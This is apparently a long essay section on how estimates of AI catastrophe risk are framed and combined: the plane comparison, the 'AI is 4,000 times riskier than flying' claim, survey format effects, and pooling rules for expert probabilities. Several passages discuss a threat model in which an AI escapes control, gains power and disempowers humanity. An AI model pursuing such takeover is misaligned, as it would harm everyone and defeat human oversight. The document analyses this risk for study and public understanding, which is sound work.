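Examples of the second premise are easy to find. In *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, the political blogger BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) follows the title question with a subtitle about a Nobel laureate who sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. The laureate, Hinton, has called this figure a wild guess, but the blogger leaves that out of both the title and the subtitle.

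The third premise is a claim about psychology, and there is some indirect evidence for it. In *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), the psychologists Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer found that people treat a more precise number as a sign that the speaker is more confident. If so, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% should sound more authoritative than Hinton's 10% to 20%, although both are judgements. But the experiments didn't test comparisons with planes. A direct test would tell one group that researchers put the risk at 10%, give another group the same figure with the plane comparison, and ask both how they think the researchers arrived at it. If the second group mentioned records and tests more often, the charge would be right.

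Everyday comparisons can also make AI estimates look less precise. An article at HuffPost Greece, which draws on *New Scientist*, compares p(doom) with several familiar risks and explains where each number comes from. A British National Lottery ticket has a 79.6% chance of winning nothing, which follows from the rules of the game. The chance of dying on the roads in a given year is roughly 0.01%, which is the number of road deaths divided by the world's population. A pandemic as severe as Covid-19 has a 2% to 3% chance of starting in any year, according to a widely used estimate based on past outbreaks and models. The article then says that p(doom) has no accepted method behind it. Readers of that comparison are unlikely to think that p(doom) was measured. So a comparison misleads people about the evidence mainly when the speaker leaves out how each number was produced.

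### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

In January 2026, Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, compared the risk from AI with the accident rate of commercial aviation in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). He reports a survey in which 94% of 933 Australians said they expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He gives the risk of flying as 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. He writes that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher according to expert assessments, and 30,000 times higher according to AI experts. He asks readers to imagine five Dreamliners crashing every day.

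Noetel also says that forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. A reader who tries to check the 4,000 figure will probably divide 2% by 1 in 30 million and get 600,000. That division makes no sense because it compares a risk over three-quarters of a century with a risk per flight, but the article doesn't give readers better numbers to use. University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats the ratios and cites a technical report from November 2025, also without showing the calculation.

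The 4,000 seems to compare expected deaths per year, since that reading fits the Dreamliner comparison. Multiplying 150 deaths a year by 4,000 gives 600,000, or about 1,640 a day, which is roughly how many people five of the largest Dreamliners carry.

The remaining inputs are a guess, but one guess fits well. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was 0.38%. The tournament also asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, and Noetel's 2% and 12% look like the answers of the superforecasters and the AI experts. Suppose that any catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of the world's eight billion people. Then the superforecasters' figures give:

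- Extinction: 0.38% of 8 billion, or 30.4 million expected deaths.
- Smaller catastrophes: the other 1.62%, times 800 million, or 13 million expected deaths.
- Total: 43.4 million, which is about 578,000 a year over 75 years, or 3,900 times the deaths from flying.

The same steps with the AI experts' 3% and 12% give about 27,700. Rounded to one significant figure, the two results are 4,000 and 30,000, which match Noetel's numbers. This doesn't prove his team worked this way, since other inputs would also give 4,000. If they did, the 12% comes from people the tournament's organisers chose for their knowledge of AI, and Noetel is wrong to say that everyone behind the 2% to 12% has a proven record in forecasting.

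Different estimates of the risk give very different multiples. The table uses a simpler method than Noetel's and counts only extinction. It multiplies eight billion deaths by the probability of extinction, spreads the result over 75 years and divides by 150. It treats every estimate as a probability of extinction by 2100, although LeCun and Irving gave no deadline.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of deaths from flying |
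|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | LeCun's upper limit | 10,700 | 70 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters' median, 2022 | 405,000 | 2,700 |
| 3% | AI experts' median, 2022 | 3.2 million | 21,000 |
| 10% | The plane comparison | 10.7 million | 71,000 |
| 50% | Irving | 53 million | 356,000 |

The headline "4,000 times riskier than flying" could have said 70 times or 356,000 times, and an expert would have stood behind either figure. The multiple has all the uncertainty of the AI estimate, but readers can no longer see it, because they know that a "2% chance by 2100" is somebody's opinion, while a multiple sounds like a laboratory result.

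The number of aviation deaths also changes from year to year. AINonline's *ICAO Flags Safety Risks as Traffic Sets Record* (2025) reports that the UN agency counted 72 deaths on scheduled flights in 2023 and 296 in 2024. Learmount's *The art, science and AI of reviewing global airline safety performance* counts 420 for 2025. If AI causes 600,000 expected deaths a year, it was over 8,000 times as deadly as flying in 2023 and about 1,400 times as deadly in 2025, even though the estimate for AI is the same in both years. Some of that difference comes from the two counts using different definitions, but most of it comes from a few crashes that happened by chance.

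A more serious problem is that deaths per year don't measure how safe flying is, because they also depend on how much people fly. AviationPros' *How Safe Is Air Travel, Really?* describes a study led by the mathematician Mihhail Berezovski that compares flying with other activities per mile, per trip, per hour, per year and over a lifetime. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *How Flying Measures Up Against Everyday Risks* (2026) explains that someone nervous about tomorrow's flight needs the risk of one trip, while yearly and lifetime risks are for comparing threats to public health. At a risk of 1 in 30 million per boarding, 150 deaths a year implies 4.5 billion boardings, or a little over one for every two people on Earth. If people flew ten times as often on equally safe planes, 1,500 would die each year, and Noetel's gap would shrink from 4,000 to 400.

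The survey question was about safety standards, so the risk of one flight might be a better yardstick. Under the reconstruction above, a person alive until 2100 would have about a 0.54% chance of being killed by AI. At a risk of 1 in 30 million per flight, that equals the risk of taking about six flights a day until then. This comparison at least includes the exposure for both risks, though the 0.54% is no better supported than before.

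Nearly anything also looks dangerous compared with flying. More than a million people die on the roads each year, so on Noetel's yearly basis road traffic is over 6,600 times as deadly as flying. That is more than his lower figure for AI, yet Australians accept the risk of driving to work. An AI catastrophe would differ from road deaths in ways that an average hides, since nobody would survive to prevent another one. But the multiple alone doesn't show whether a risk 4,000 times that of flying is unacceptable or one that people routinely take.

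Noetel's basic claim still holds. By the table's method, AI matches the death toll from flying if the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 700,000. Almost no expert who gives a number puts it that low, and Huang's 0% was only for 2030. Noetel could have written that AI falls short of aviation's safety record on almost any published estimate, which would have been true and hard to misread.

At least one reader seems to have misread the version he did write. Academic Jobs' *UQ Reveals Australia's AI Safety Gap is 4000 Times Bigger Than Thought* retells the comparison as a gap in failure rates, with AI systems failing once in 1,000 to 10,000 uses and aviation once in 100 million. Those rates would make the gap 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold, and they have nothing to do with anyone's forecast of a catastrophe. The article, on a university recruitment site, isn't careful, and one example is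 weak evidence of how common the mistake is. Still, its author mistook judgements for a measured failure rate, as we would expect if the third premise of the charge is true.

### How the format changes the answer

Comparisons can change the size of an estimate as well as how authoritative it seems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with college graduates, the median estimate for human extinction was 5% when people gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after reading about rare events. By the table's method, the first answer implies about 36,000 times as many deaths a year as flying, and the second about a twentieth as many. A survey could therefore suggest that the public thinks the risk is much larger or much smaller than that of flying, depending on which version of the question people received.

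The listed rare events were in effect everyday comparisons, and they seem to have made extinction look less likely. The plane comparison probably makes extinction look more likely, because the only risk it includes is 10%.

The experiment changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which mattered more. In the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader thought the format alone would have a large effect. People associate odds such as one in a million with lotteries, and percentages with elections, so somebody who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" may write 0.1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds. Another reader thought the examples caused most of the effect. He suggested a fairer experiment in which the percentage group also sees rare events, while the odds group sees common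 ones, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

An employee of the institute wrote there, in a personal capacity, that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that an effect smaller than a factor of nearly a million could still be very large. If experts' answers fell by only a factor of a thousand, a median of 3% would become 0.003%. Grace's reasons for doubting that researchers round up from tiny numbers count against such a large fall, but nobody in the discussion could cite an experiment on experts.

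Noetel's survey shows a milder effect of the same kind. Half of the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, which leaves up to half who would accept it or weren't sure. Even if the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, a 1% chance by 2100 would mean about 700 times as many expected deaths a year as flying. Yet 94% of the same people asked for aviation's standards, so many of them can't have had aviation's death rate in mind. The benefits offered in the question about a 1% chance explain some of the difference. But respondents may simply have meant that they want AI strictly regulated, and used aviation as a familiar example.

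### When the answers agree

People also trust a number more when several sources give the same one. Kauk questioned 241 language models in November 2026, and their estimates averaged 10.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If these were independent readings from an instrument, the margin of error would be 1.96 × 4.6/√241, or about 0.6 points. That would put the risk between 9.6% and 10.8%, a far narrower range than human experts have ever produced.

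That margin is useless as a measure of the risk because the models were probably trained on the same surveys, so their answers aren't independent. Collecting more of these answers doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

Newer models also agree more closely with one another. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 points among models released before March 2026 and 3.4 among those released since, while the typical estimate did not change. Kauk mentions two possible explanations, that newer models understand their own abilities better or that they share more of their training data. Training a model without the published estimates and then asking it for its own estimate could help distinguish between them. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates, but at the highest setting it raised the upper end of their ranges by 2.7 points.

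AI systems give different numbers when asked different questions. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of specific disasters by specific dates. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These figures are compatible with the 10%, which had no deadline and included outcomes in which nobody dies. But a journalist who reports a chatbot's p(doom) of 10% as a second opinion would be repeating the survey results.

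### The case for keeping the number

One defence of the plane sentence is that it makes no claim about AI at all. "You wouldn't board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing" is a statement about what risks people accept, and it would be true if AI had never existed. Anyone who says only this needs no evidence for the 10%. The trouble is that people rarely say only this. To get from the plane to any conclusion about AI, the speaker has to add that the risk from AI is about 10%, and then the charge applies to the added part. (A speaker may say instead that even a much smaller risk would be unacceptable, which is an argument about what to do and needs a separate defence.)

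A better defence is that, without a number, most people would fall back on a vague phrase like "serious risk". In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed to that wording. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they hadn't noticed at the time.

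Public polls on AI have this problem too. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25% of Australians believe AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years. Both Yampolskiy and somebody who puts the chance at one in a million could agree with that statement. The figure was 20% in 2023, so worry is growing, but the poll can't show how large respondents think the risk is.

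Vague words also let people make forecasts that nobody can mark wrong. Harford credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock with noticing that pundits like to do this, for example by warning that a country "may soon be facing" a currency crisis. A forecast with a number and a date can be checked. Nobody would be left to check a forecast of extinction if it came true, but numbers still let people check whether a forecaster's estimates agree with one another.

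The strongest evidence that precise probabilities carry information comes from geopolitical forecasting. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman, Tetlock and three colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world events and rounded them to match the vocabulary that analysts commonly use. With seven phrases ranging from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", for example, all forecasts that fit the same phrase get the same number. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. For good forecasters on those questions, differences as small as 60% versus 68% were informative, although critics had called them arbitrary.

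The tournament's questions had answers within months or a year or two, and forecasters could learn from their mistakes. The result therefore doesn't show that the difference between 10% and 13% is informative for an AI catastrophe, only that people shouldn't assume in advance that it isn't. The usual verbal terms would also hide meaningful differences between AI estimates. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "unlikely" covers everything from 0% to 33%, so Hubinger and LeCun could both call extinction by AI unlikely, and a reader would think they agreed.

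Even an accurate estimate can leave out important information. Harford retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want, and they may have been right, but they hadn't considered that people might want it in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, someone given a p(doom) of 10% learns little about what to guard against.

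### Saying how much is known

The simplest remedy is to give a range and make clear what it describes. Hinton's 10% to 20% expresses his own uncertainty. The 0% to 70% range that covers the middle 90% of AI researchers in 2023 shows how much their single answers differed. A third kind of range, the confidence interval, looks the most scientific and is the easiest to misunderstand. When the Forecasting Research Institute published its tournament results, a reader was surprised at how narrow some of its 95% confidence intervals for extinction were, with upper ends only two to five times the lower ends. Another reader explained that the intervals were for the median forecaster in each group. They show how much the median might have changed with different participants, not how unsure any participant was or how far the median might be from the truth.

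Speakers sometimes avoid ranges because they fear sounding ignorant. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how expressing uncertainty affects trust in figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Adding a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a verbal warning that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. Those ranges were narrow, though, so the result shouldn't be expected to hold for a range as wide as 0% to 70%.

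The IPCC judges likelihood and confidence separately, while a single percentage combines them. It describes likelihood in fixed phrases, such as "very likely" for a chance of at least 90%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. Under IPCC guidance, authors should state a likelihood mostly when confidence is high. They should report low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and should explain why they are reporting them. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers took the likelihood phrases to mean something much closer to even odds than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

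Under these rules, a statement about AI would describe the evidence as limited, agreement as low and confidence as therefore very low, and explain that the subject is included because extinction would be so bad. It probably wouldn't include a likelihood. Gold, the engineer who wants people to stop quoting percentages, is asking for roughly this. The drawback is that readers couldn't tell whether the experts' typical answer was 5% or one in a billion.

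Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into the quality of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the likely effect of new information. This division is more useful here because it identifies the kind of doubt surrounding the number. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), they gave national security professionals descriptions of risky decisions and varied the three components separately. Each had its own effect on how the professionals judged the decisions, so practitioners as well as theorists can follow the distinction.

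The evidence on AI catastrophe is poor, and opinions vary very widely. It is harder to say how new information would affect those opinions, because the sceptics in the 2023 study hardly changed their views in response to arguments but expected that a real demonstration would change them.

A version of the plane sentence that meets all these demands might go like this:

> Nobody has ever flown an aircraft like this one, so there are no crash records. Engineers were asked for the chance that it will kill its passengers or never let them off. The middle half of the answers fell between 1% and 25%, while a few engineers said almost zero and a few said almost certain. They have no tested way to find out who is right. Arguing has changed few minds, though some engineers say test flights would change theirs.

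The 1% and 25% come from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, and the passengers who can never get off stand for permanent disempowerment. The new version is more than seven times as long as the old one, which makes it too long for a placard. A speaker who has time for only one sentence can use the old version and add, as Hinton did in his interview, that the 10% is a guess.

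## Combining expert estimates that run from near zero to near certain

At the end of the 2023 study of disagreement, the sceptics' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. An official who respects both groups could keep the whole range from 0.12% to 20% as an imprecise credence, one option described by Elkin and Pettigrew in *Opinion Pooling* (2024). But calculating expected deaths as a single number requires a single probability. The usual way to get one is pooling, combining several people's probabilities by a stated rule. With estimates this far apart, two respectable rules give answers that differ by a factor of six.

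### Three rules

Suppose n people give the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.

- The average is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.
- The median is the middle estimate when they are in order, or the average of the middle two if n is even.
- The geometric mean of odds first needs each probability as odds, o = p / (1 − p). Multiply all the odds together and take the nth root, which gives G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n). The pooled probability is G / (1 + G).

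The average of 20% and 0.12% is 10.1%. The median is also 10.1%, because the median of two estimates is their average. Under the odds rule, 20% becomes odds of 0.25 and 0.12% becomes odds of about 0.0012. Their product is 0.0003, and its square root is 0.0173, which gives a pooled probability of 1.7%.

| Estimates | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% and 20% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
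| 0.01% and 99% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.01%, 0.38%, 3%, 10% and 99% | 22.5% | 3% | 4.0% |

The second row pools LeCun's estimate with Yampolskiy's. The third adds the 2022 median estimates of superforecasters and AI experts, and the 10% figure from the plane comparison. These people weren't all answering the same question, so the third row only illustrates the pooling rules.

The average, 10.1%, is halfway between the two estimates in percentage points but much closer to the higher one in ratio, since it is about half of 20% and 84 times 0.12%. The concerned group contributes 10 percentage points to the average and the sceptics contribute 0.06. If the sceptics had said one in a billion, the average would still be 10%, because the average of two estimates can never be less than half of the higher one. The odds rule works in ratios, so the odds for its 1.7% are about 14 times those for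 the lower estimate and about a fourteenth of those for the higher one.

The odds rule, however, depends heavily on digits that nobody can defend. If LeCun's 0.01% in the third row became one in a billion, the pooled figure would drop from 4.0% to 0.4%. If Yampolskiy's 99% became 99.999%, it would rise to 14%. The average would hardly change in either case. The median wouldn't change at all, but it would also stay at 3% if the person who said 10% switched to 90%.

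### A single flight

There is a good argument for the average when the decision concerns one flight. Suppose a plane's crash probability is either 20% or 0.12%, and you give each possibility a credence of 50%. The plane can crash in two ways, as a dangerous plane or as a fairly safe one, so you add the two chances:

P(crash) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.0012 = 0.1006

If you give credence wᵢ to the crash probability being pᵢ, and the credences add up to 1, your probability of a crash is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, the average of the figures weighted by how much you believe each one.

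You can check the result by counting. Among 20,000 such planes, half of each kind, 2,000 of the dangerous ones and 12 of the others would crash on their first flight. That is 2,012 in total, or 10.06%. An insurer who used the odds rule would expect only about 340 crashes and charge too little to cover the claims.

For a single flight, uncertainty about the crash probability matters only through its effect on the average. A plane known to have a 10.06% chance of crashing is as dangerous to board as one whose chance is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%. This is true even if a nervous passenger feels that the second plane is worse, or that the dispute leaves some hope.

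### Ten flights

A run of safe flights should lower your estimate of the disputed plane's risk but leave the other plane's at the known 10.06%. Suppose the disputed plane completes ten flights safely and its crash probability stays the same throughout. If that probability is 20%, the chance of ten safe flights is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. If it is 0.12%, the chance is 98.8%. Your credence in the higher figure should therefore fall from 50% to 10.7/(10.7 + 98.8), or 9.8%. The risk on the next flight is then 0.098 × 20% + 0.902 × 0.12%, or about 2.1%.

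Pooling the estimates before working out the risk of a series of flights is also a mistake. Before take-off, the chance that the disputed plane survives all ten flights is the average of 10.7% and 98.8%, or 55%. Treating the pooled 10.06% as the known risk of every flight would instead give 0.8994¹⁰, or 35%. Over a hundred flights, the correct chance of survival is 44%, while the mistaken method gives about one in 40,000.

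An AI catastrophe is more like the crash of a single flight with everyone on board. Years without one provide some evidence about the risk, but that evidence builds up slowly. If the concerned group's 20% is spread evenly over 75 years, it comes to about 0.3% a year, and ten years without a catastrophe would lower an observer's credence in that group's figure only from 50% to 49.3%. Those years would be stronger evidence if the concerned group expected most of the danger to fall within them, for example soon after AI systems first outperform people at nearly everything.

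### How 18.7% became 1.6%

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates's entry in a 2022 essay contest, is the best-known attempt to pool AI estimates with the odds rule. Bates arrived at a 1.6% chance of catastrophe. The contest's organiser, a charitable fund called the Future Fund, put the chance at 15% if advanced AI is built, and had said that a figure as low as 3% would change its plans.

The essay uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, given the ones before it. The combined answers were:

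| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic | 62.5% |
| The AI gets into situations where it can do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

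The third step is there because Bates was estimating only the risk from AI that escapes control. Multiplying the estimates for each step gives 18.7%. When asked directly for the chance of the whole sequence, the respondents gave 23.2%, which is reasonably close.

Bates then drew one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second, and so on through all six, and multiplied the draws. After 5,000 repetitions, about half of the products were below 3% and about 5% were 50% or higher. A single low answer can make the product small. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth draw of 100% can't raise that. The geometric mean of odds of all 5,000 products was 1.6%, and Bates called this the community's best guess.

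Critics noticed that the average of the same products was 9.65%, so most of the difference between Bates's estimate and the Future Fund's came from the choice of pooling rule. The 1.6% is also hard to reconcile with Bates's own results. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, that alone contributes at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

The odds rule also gives different answers depending on when it is applied. Bates had already used it to combine the 42 answers to each step, and multiplying those figures gave 18.7%. Using it after the multiplication gave 1.6%. With the average, the order makes almost no difference, because the average of a product of independent draws equals the product of their averages. (Bates found 9.74% one way and 9.65% the other, and put the gap down to missing answers.)

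Bates took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord ask why we see no aliens when standard estimates imply many civilisations. Scott Alexander explained their answer with a story that Bates quotes. God tosses a coin and makes ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but an empty sky should surprise nobody because it happens half the time. One critic replied that this reasoning works for a number of civilisations but not for a probability. If God tosses a coin to decide whether our chance of extinction is 3% or 33%, our chance of extinction is the average, 18%. This objection seems right, and it is the same as the one-flight argument.

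There were other problems, some of which Bates had already admitted. Drawing each step's estimate from a different person assumes that the answers are unrelated, but someone who is hopeful about one step may be hopeful about the next. Keeping each respondent's six answers together raised the pooled figure to about 2.3%, and removing outlying answers raised it to about 7%. Carlsmith's model may also understate the risk, because it makes catastrophe depend on six things all happening. A pessimist can instead make survival depend on six things all going well, which at 50% each gives a 1.6% chance of survival.

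Bates cared more about the spread of estimates than the headline figure, and the essay is more convincing on the spread. In reply to the critics, Bates described a house that has a 50% chance of catching fire each year if a bad electrician did the wiring, and about a 1% chance if somebody else did. An insurer who thinks the two equally likely should charge for a 25.5% risk in the first year. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because the sensible response is to rewire the house in one case and do very little in the other. Bates similarly wants funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, a recommendation that does not follow from either pooling rule.

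### What the experts know in common

The one-flight argument depends on one of the two figures being correct and the other adding nothing. That usually isn't true of experts' estimates, because each may be partly right.

Suppose two experts both start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that cuts the odds of a catastrophe to a third, bringing their estimates down to 25%. Every rule in the table would combine these estimates into 25%, but the two pieces of evidence together make the odds nine to one against, which is 10%. If both experts had instead started at 10% and risen to 25% on independent evidence, the correct answer would have been 50%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which gives this example, concludes that none of the simple rules is right when experts have independent evidence, and that the starting point matters.

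AI researchers read mostly the same papers, so their evidence overlaps a great deal. One of the essay's readers simulated an extreme case of overlap in which all the experts watch the same evidence arrive but stop watching at different times. The odds rule beat the average, because an expert with a more extreme estimate has usually watched for longer. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on real forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the odds rule was also more accurate there than either the average or the median.

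This is the strongest evidence for the odds rule, but it may not apply to AI. An estimate of 0.01% deserves extra trust if its author has seen more evidence than other people, and nobody thinks LeCun has much evidence that Hinton and Bengio have missed. A number near zero also doesn't always need more evidence than one in the middle. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two people forecasting twenty coin tosses. One gives every possible sequence about one chance in a million. The other gives a particular sequence 10%, and must know something remarkable about the coin to do so. Whether 0.12% or 20% is the remarkable claim about AI depends on your starting assumptions. The sceptics assume that the world usually changes slowly, so they think the 20% needs explaining.

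The odds rule can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, each outcome should get a pooled probability of one third, which is what averaging gives. The odds rule gives each 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of the first outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the second and third separately. A pooled figure for "AI catastrophe" could therefore change because a survey split it into extinction and disempowerment.

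Averaging can also give absurd results. Suppose nine people say a lottery ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket a bargain. A reader of the essay offered this as a counterexample, and another reply gave a different case with the same numbers. Nine people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. They judge from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that it belongs to the virus that causes Covid-19, and says one in ten. We should ignore the tenth person in the first case and the other nine in the second, but a formula that takes only the numbers must give the same answer in both.

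### Do the extremes deserve equal weight?

Philosophers have argued about a smaller version of this problem for two decades. In an example from David Christensen that Elkin and Pettigrew quote, friends at a restaurant agree to split the bill equally. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, but a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen says you should become much less confident in your answer and treat the two as equally likely. You can't dismiss your friend's answer because you think $45 is wrong, since that relies on the calculation in dispute. You would need an independent reason, such as knowing that your friend has drunk a lot of wine.

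Adam Elga reached a similar conclusion in 2007 and called it the equal weight view. On this view, if you thought beforehand that you and a friend were equally likely to judge a claim correctly, after you disagree you should think you are 50% likely to be right. Elga finds it absurd to treat the disagreement itself as evidence that you are the better judge.

Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the two people were arguing about. Suppose the published arguments about AI support a 1% probability of catastrophe, and two equally able readers come away with 1% and 99%. Splitting the difference moves both to 50%. It would do the same if the arguments supported 99%, so what the arguments support would not affect where the readers end up. Kelly first held that the two opinions cancel out, leaving each person with the original evidence. He later accepted that a peer's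 opinion can be a good reason to lose confidence, but he still thinks how far to move depends on everything you know, including the original evidence.

Kelly's objection seems right in clear cases. Jennifer Lackey describes a colleague, Harry, who suddenly denies that two and two make four. You would conclude that something is wrong with Harry and keep your belief. But in the AI dispute, the objection is more useful to a participant than to an official. LeCun can go back over the arguments and decide that Yampolskiy has made a mistake. An official who could do that reliably wouldn't need to pool their estimates. It is also hard to dismiss either camp as you would dismiss Harry, since each group in the 2023 study could explain the other's case well.

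An official who accepts equal weights still has to choose a rule, because the average and the odds rule both treat LeCun and Yampolskiy equally, but the average gives 49.5% and the odds rule gives 9.0%. Elkin and Pettigrew are unsure whether defenders of the equal weight view would accept every rule with equal weights. Elga's wording fits the average better, since the one-flight argument was based on a 50% chance that each person is right.

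A simpler reason not to give LeCun and Yampolskiy half the weight each is that they are paired only for having the lowest and highest estimates. Pooling just those two leaves out most researchers, whose estimates fall somewhere in between. The 1,321 answers to the 2023 survey of AI researchers averaged 16.2%, about a third of the two men's average.

### The chance that an argument is wrong

Some extreme estimates deserve less trust however able their authors are. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report can only give the probability if its argument is sound, and a reader also has to allow for a hidden mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

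P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is. The chance of a catastrophe with a flawed argument is then one in a million, and the chance of one with a sound argument is too small to matter. The reader's probability should therefore be about one in a million, a thousand times the report's. It would be almost the same if the report's estimate were one in a trillion.

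One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny given to the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

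Ord and colleagues were writing about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for such a disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a probability that low. Ord and colleagues concluded that the collider's risks were larger than the official estimates, though not necessarily large. They say that an extra one-in-a-million chance deserves attention if the outcome is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

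An estimate can't be lower than the chance that its argument is flawed multiplied by the risk that remains if it is. People sometimes leave out the second factor when they summarise the paper, which makes the limit too high. LeCun's 0.01% depends on the argument that engineers will make AI safe step by step, as they did with airliners, even though the figure isn't a calculation. Suppose the risk is zero if that argument is right and 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers in 2023, if it is wrong. LeCun can then hold 0.01% only if he is at least 99.8% sure of the argument.

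He could reach such a low estimate more easily with several arguments. Three independent arguments, each 90% reliable, would all fail one time in a thousand, and 5% of that is 0.005%. But this calculation holds only if the arguments are in fact independent. The DC-10's three hydraulic systems were designed to be independent, yet a single engine failure disabled all three on a 1989 flight.

The same reasoning applies to near-certainty, as Ord and colleagues point out in passing. Yampolskiy's 99% leaves 1% for all the ways things might turn out well, including those in which his argument is mistaken. If the risk without that argument is again 5%, he has to be at least 98.9% sure that the argument is correct. Whether he or LeCun needs to be more confident depends on the 5% figure. If it is replaced with the superforecasters' 0.38%, LeCun needs to be 97.4% sure and Yampolskiy 99.0%.

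Either man might answer that he has already allowed for his own mistakes. Then he is claiming all the confidence these figures express, which is a lot to claim about a technology that doesn't exist yet. In 2022 the superforecasters were 97.7% sure that AI wouldn't reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. One miss doesn't make them bad forecasters, but it is a reminder that forecasters can feel nearly certain and still be wrong.

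A small chance that an argument is wrong hardly changes a moderate estimate. Ord and colleagues give the example of a change from 10% to 10.001%. But arguments about AI are probably much less reliable than published physics. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the argument for a 10% risk is flawed, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%, their combined estimate is 5.5%. Doubt about an argument therefore moves high and low estimates towards what the doubter would have believed without it, and people disagree about that too.

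### Who ends up giving an estimate

Weights also depend on how people came to be in the sample. In Bates's survey, the 14 respondents who called themselves experts gave answers that multiply to 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for the whole group. Most of the gap came from one step, whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* suggests that the experts were more worried because only worried people take the trouble to become experts. That is plausible and a reason to discount their number somewhat, but not to ignore it, since people may also become worried by learning about the subject.

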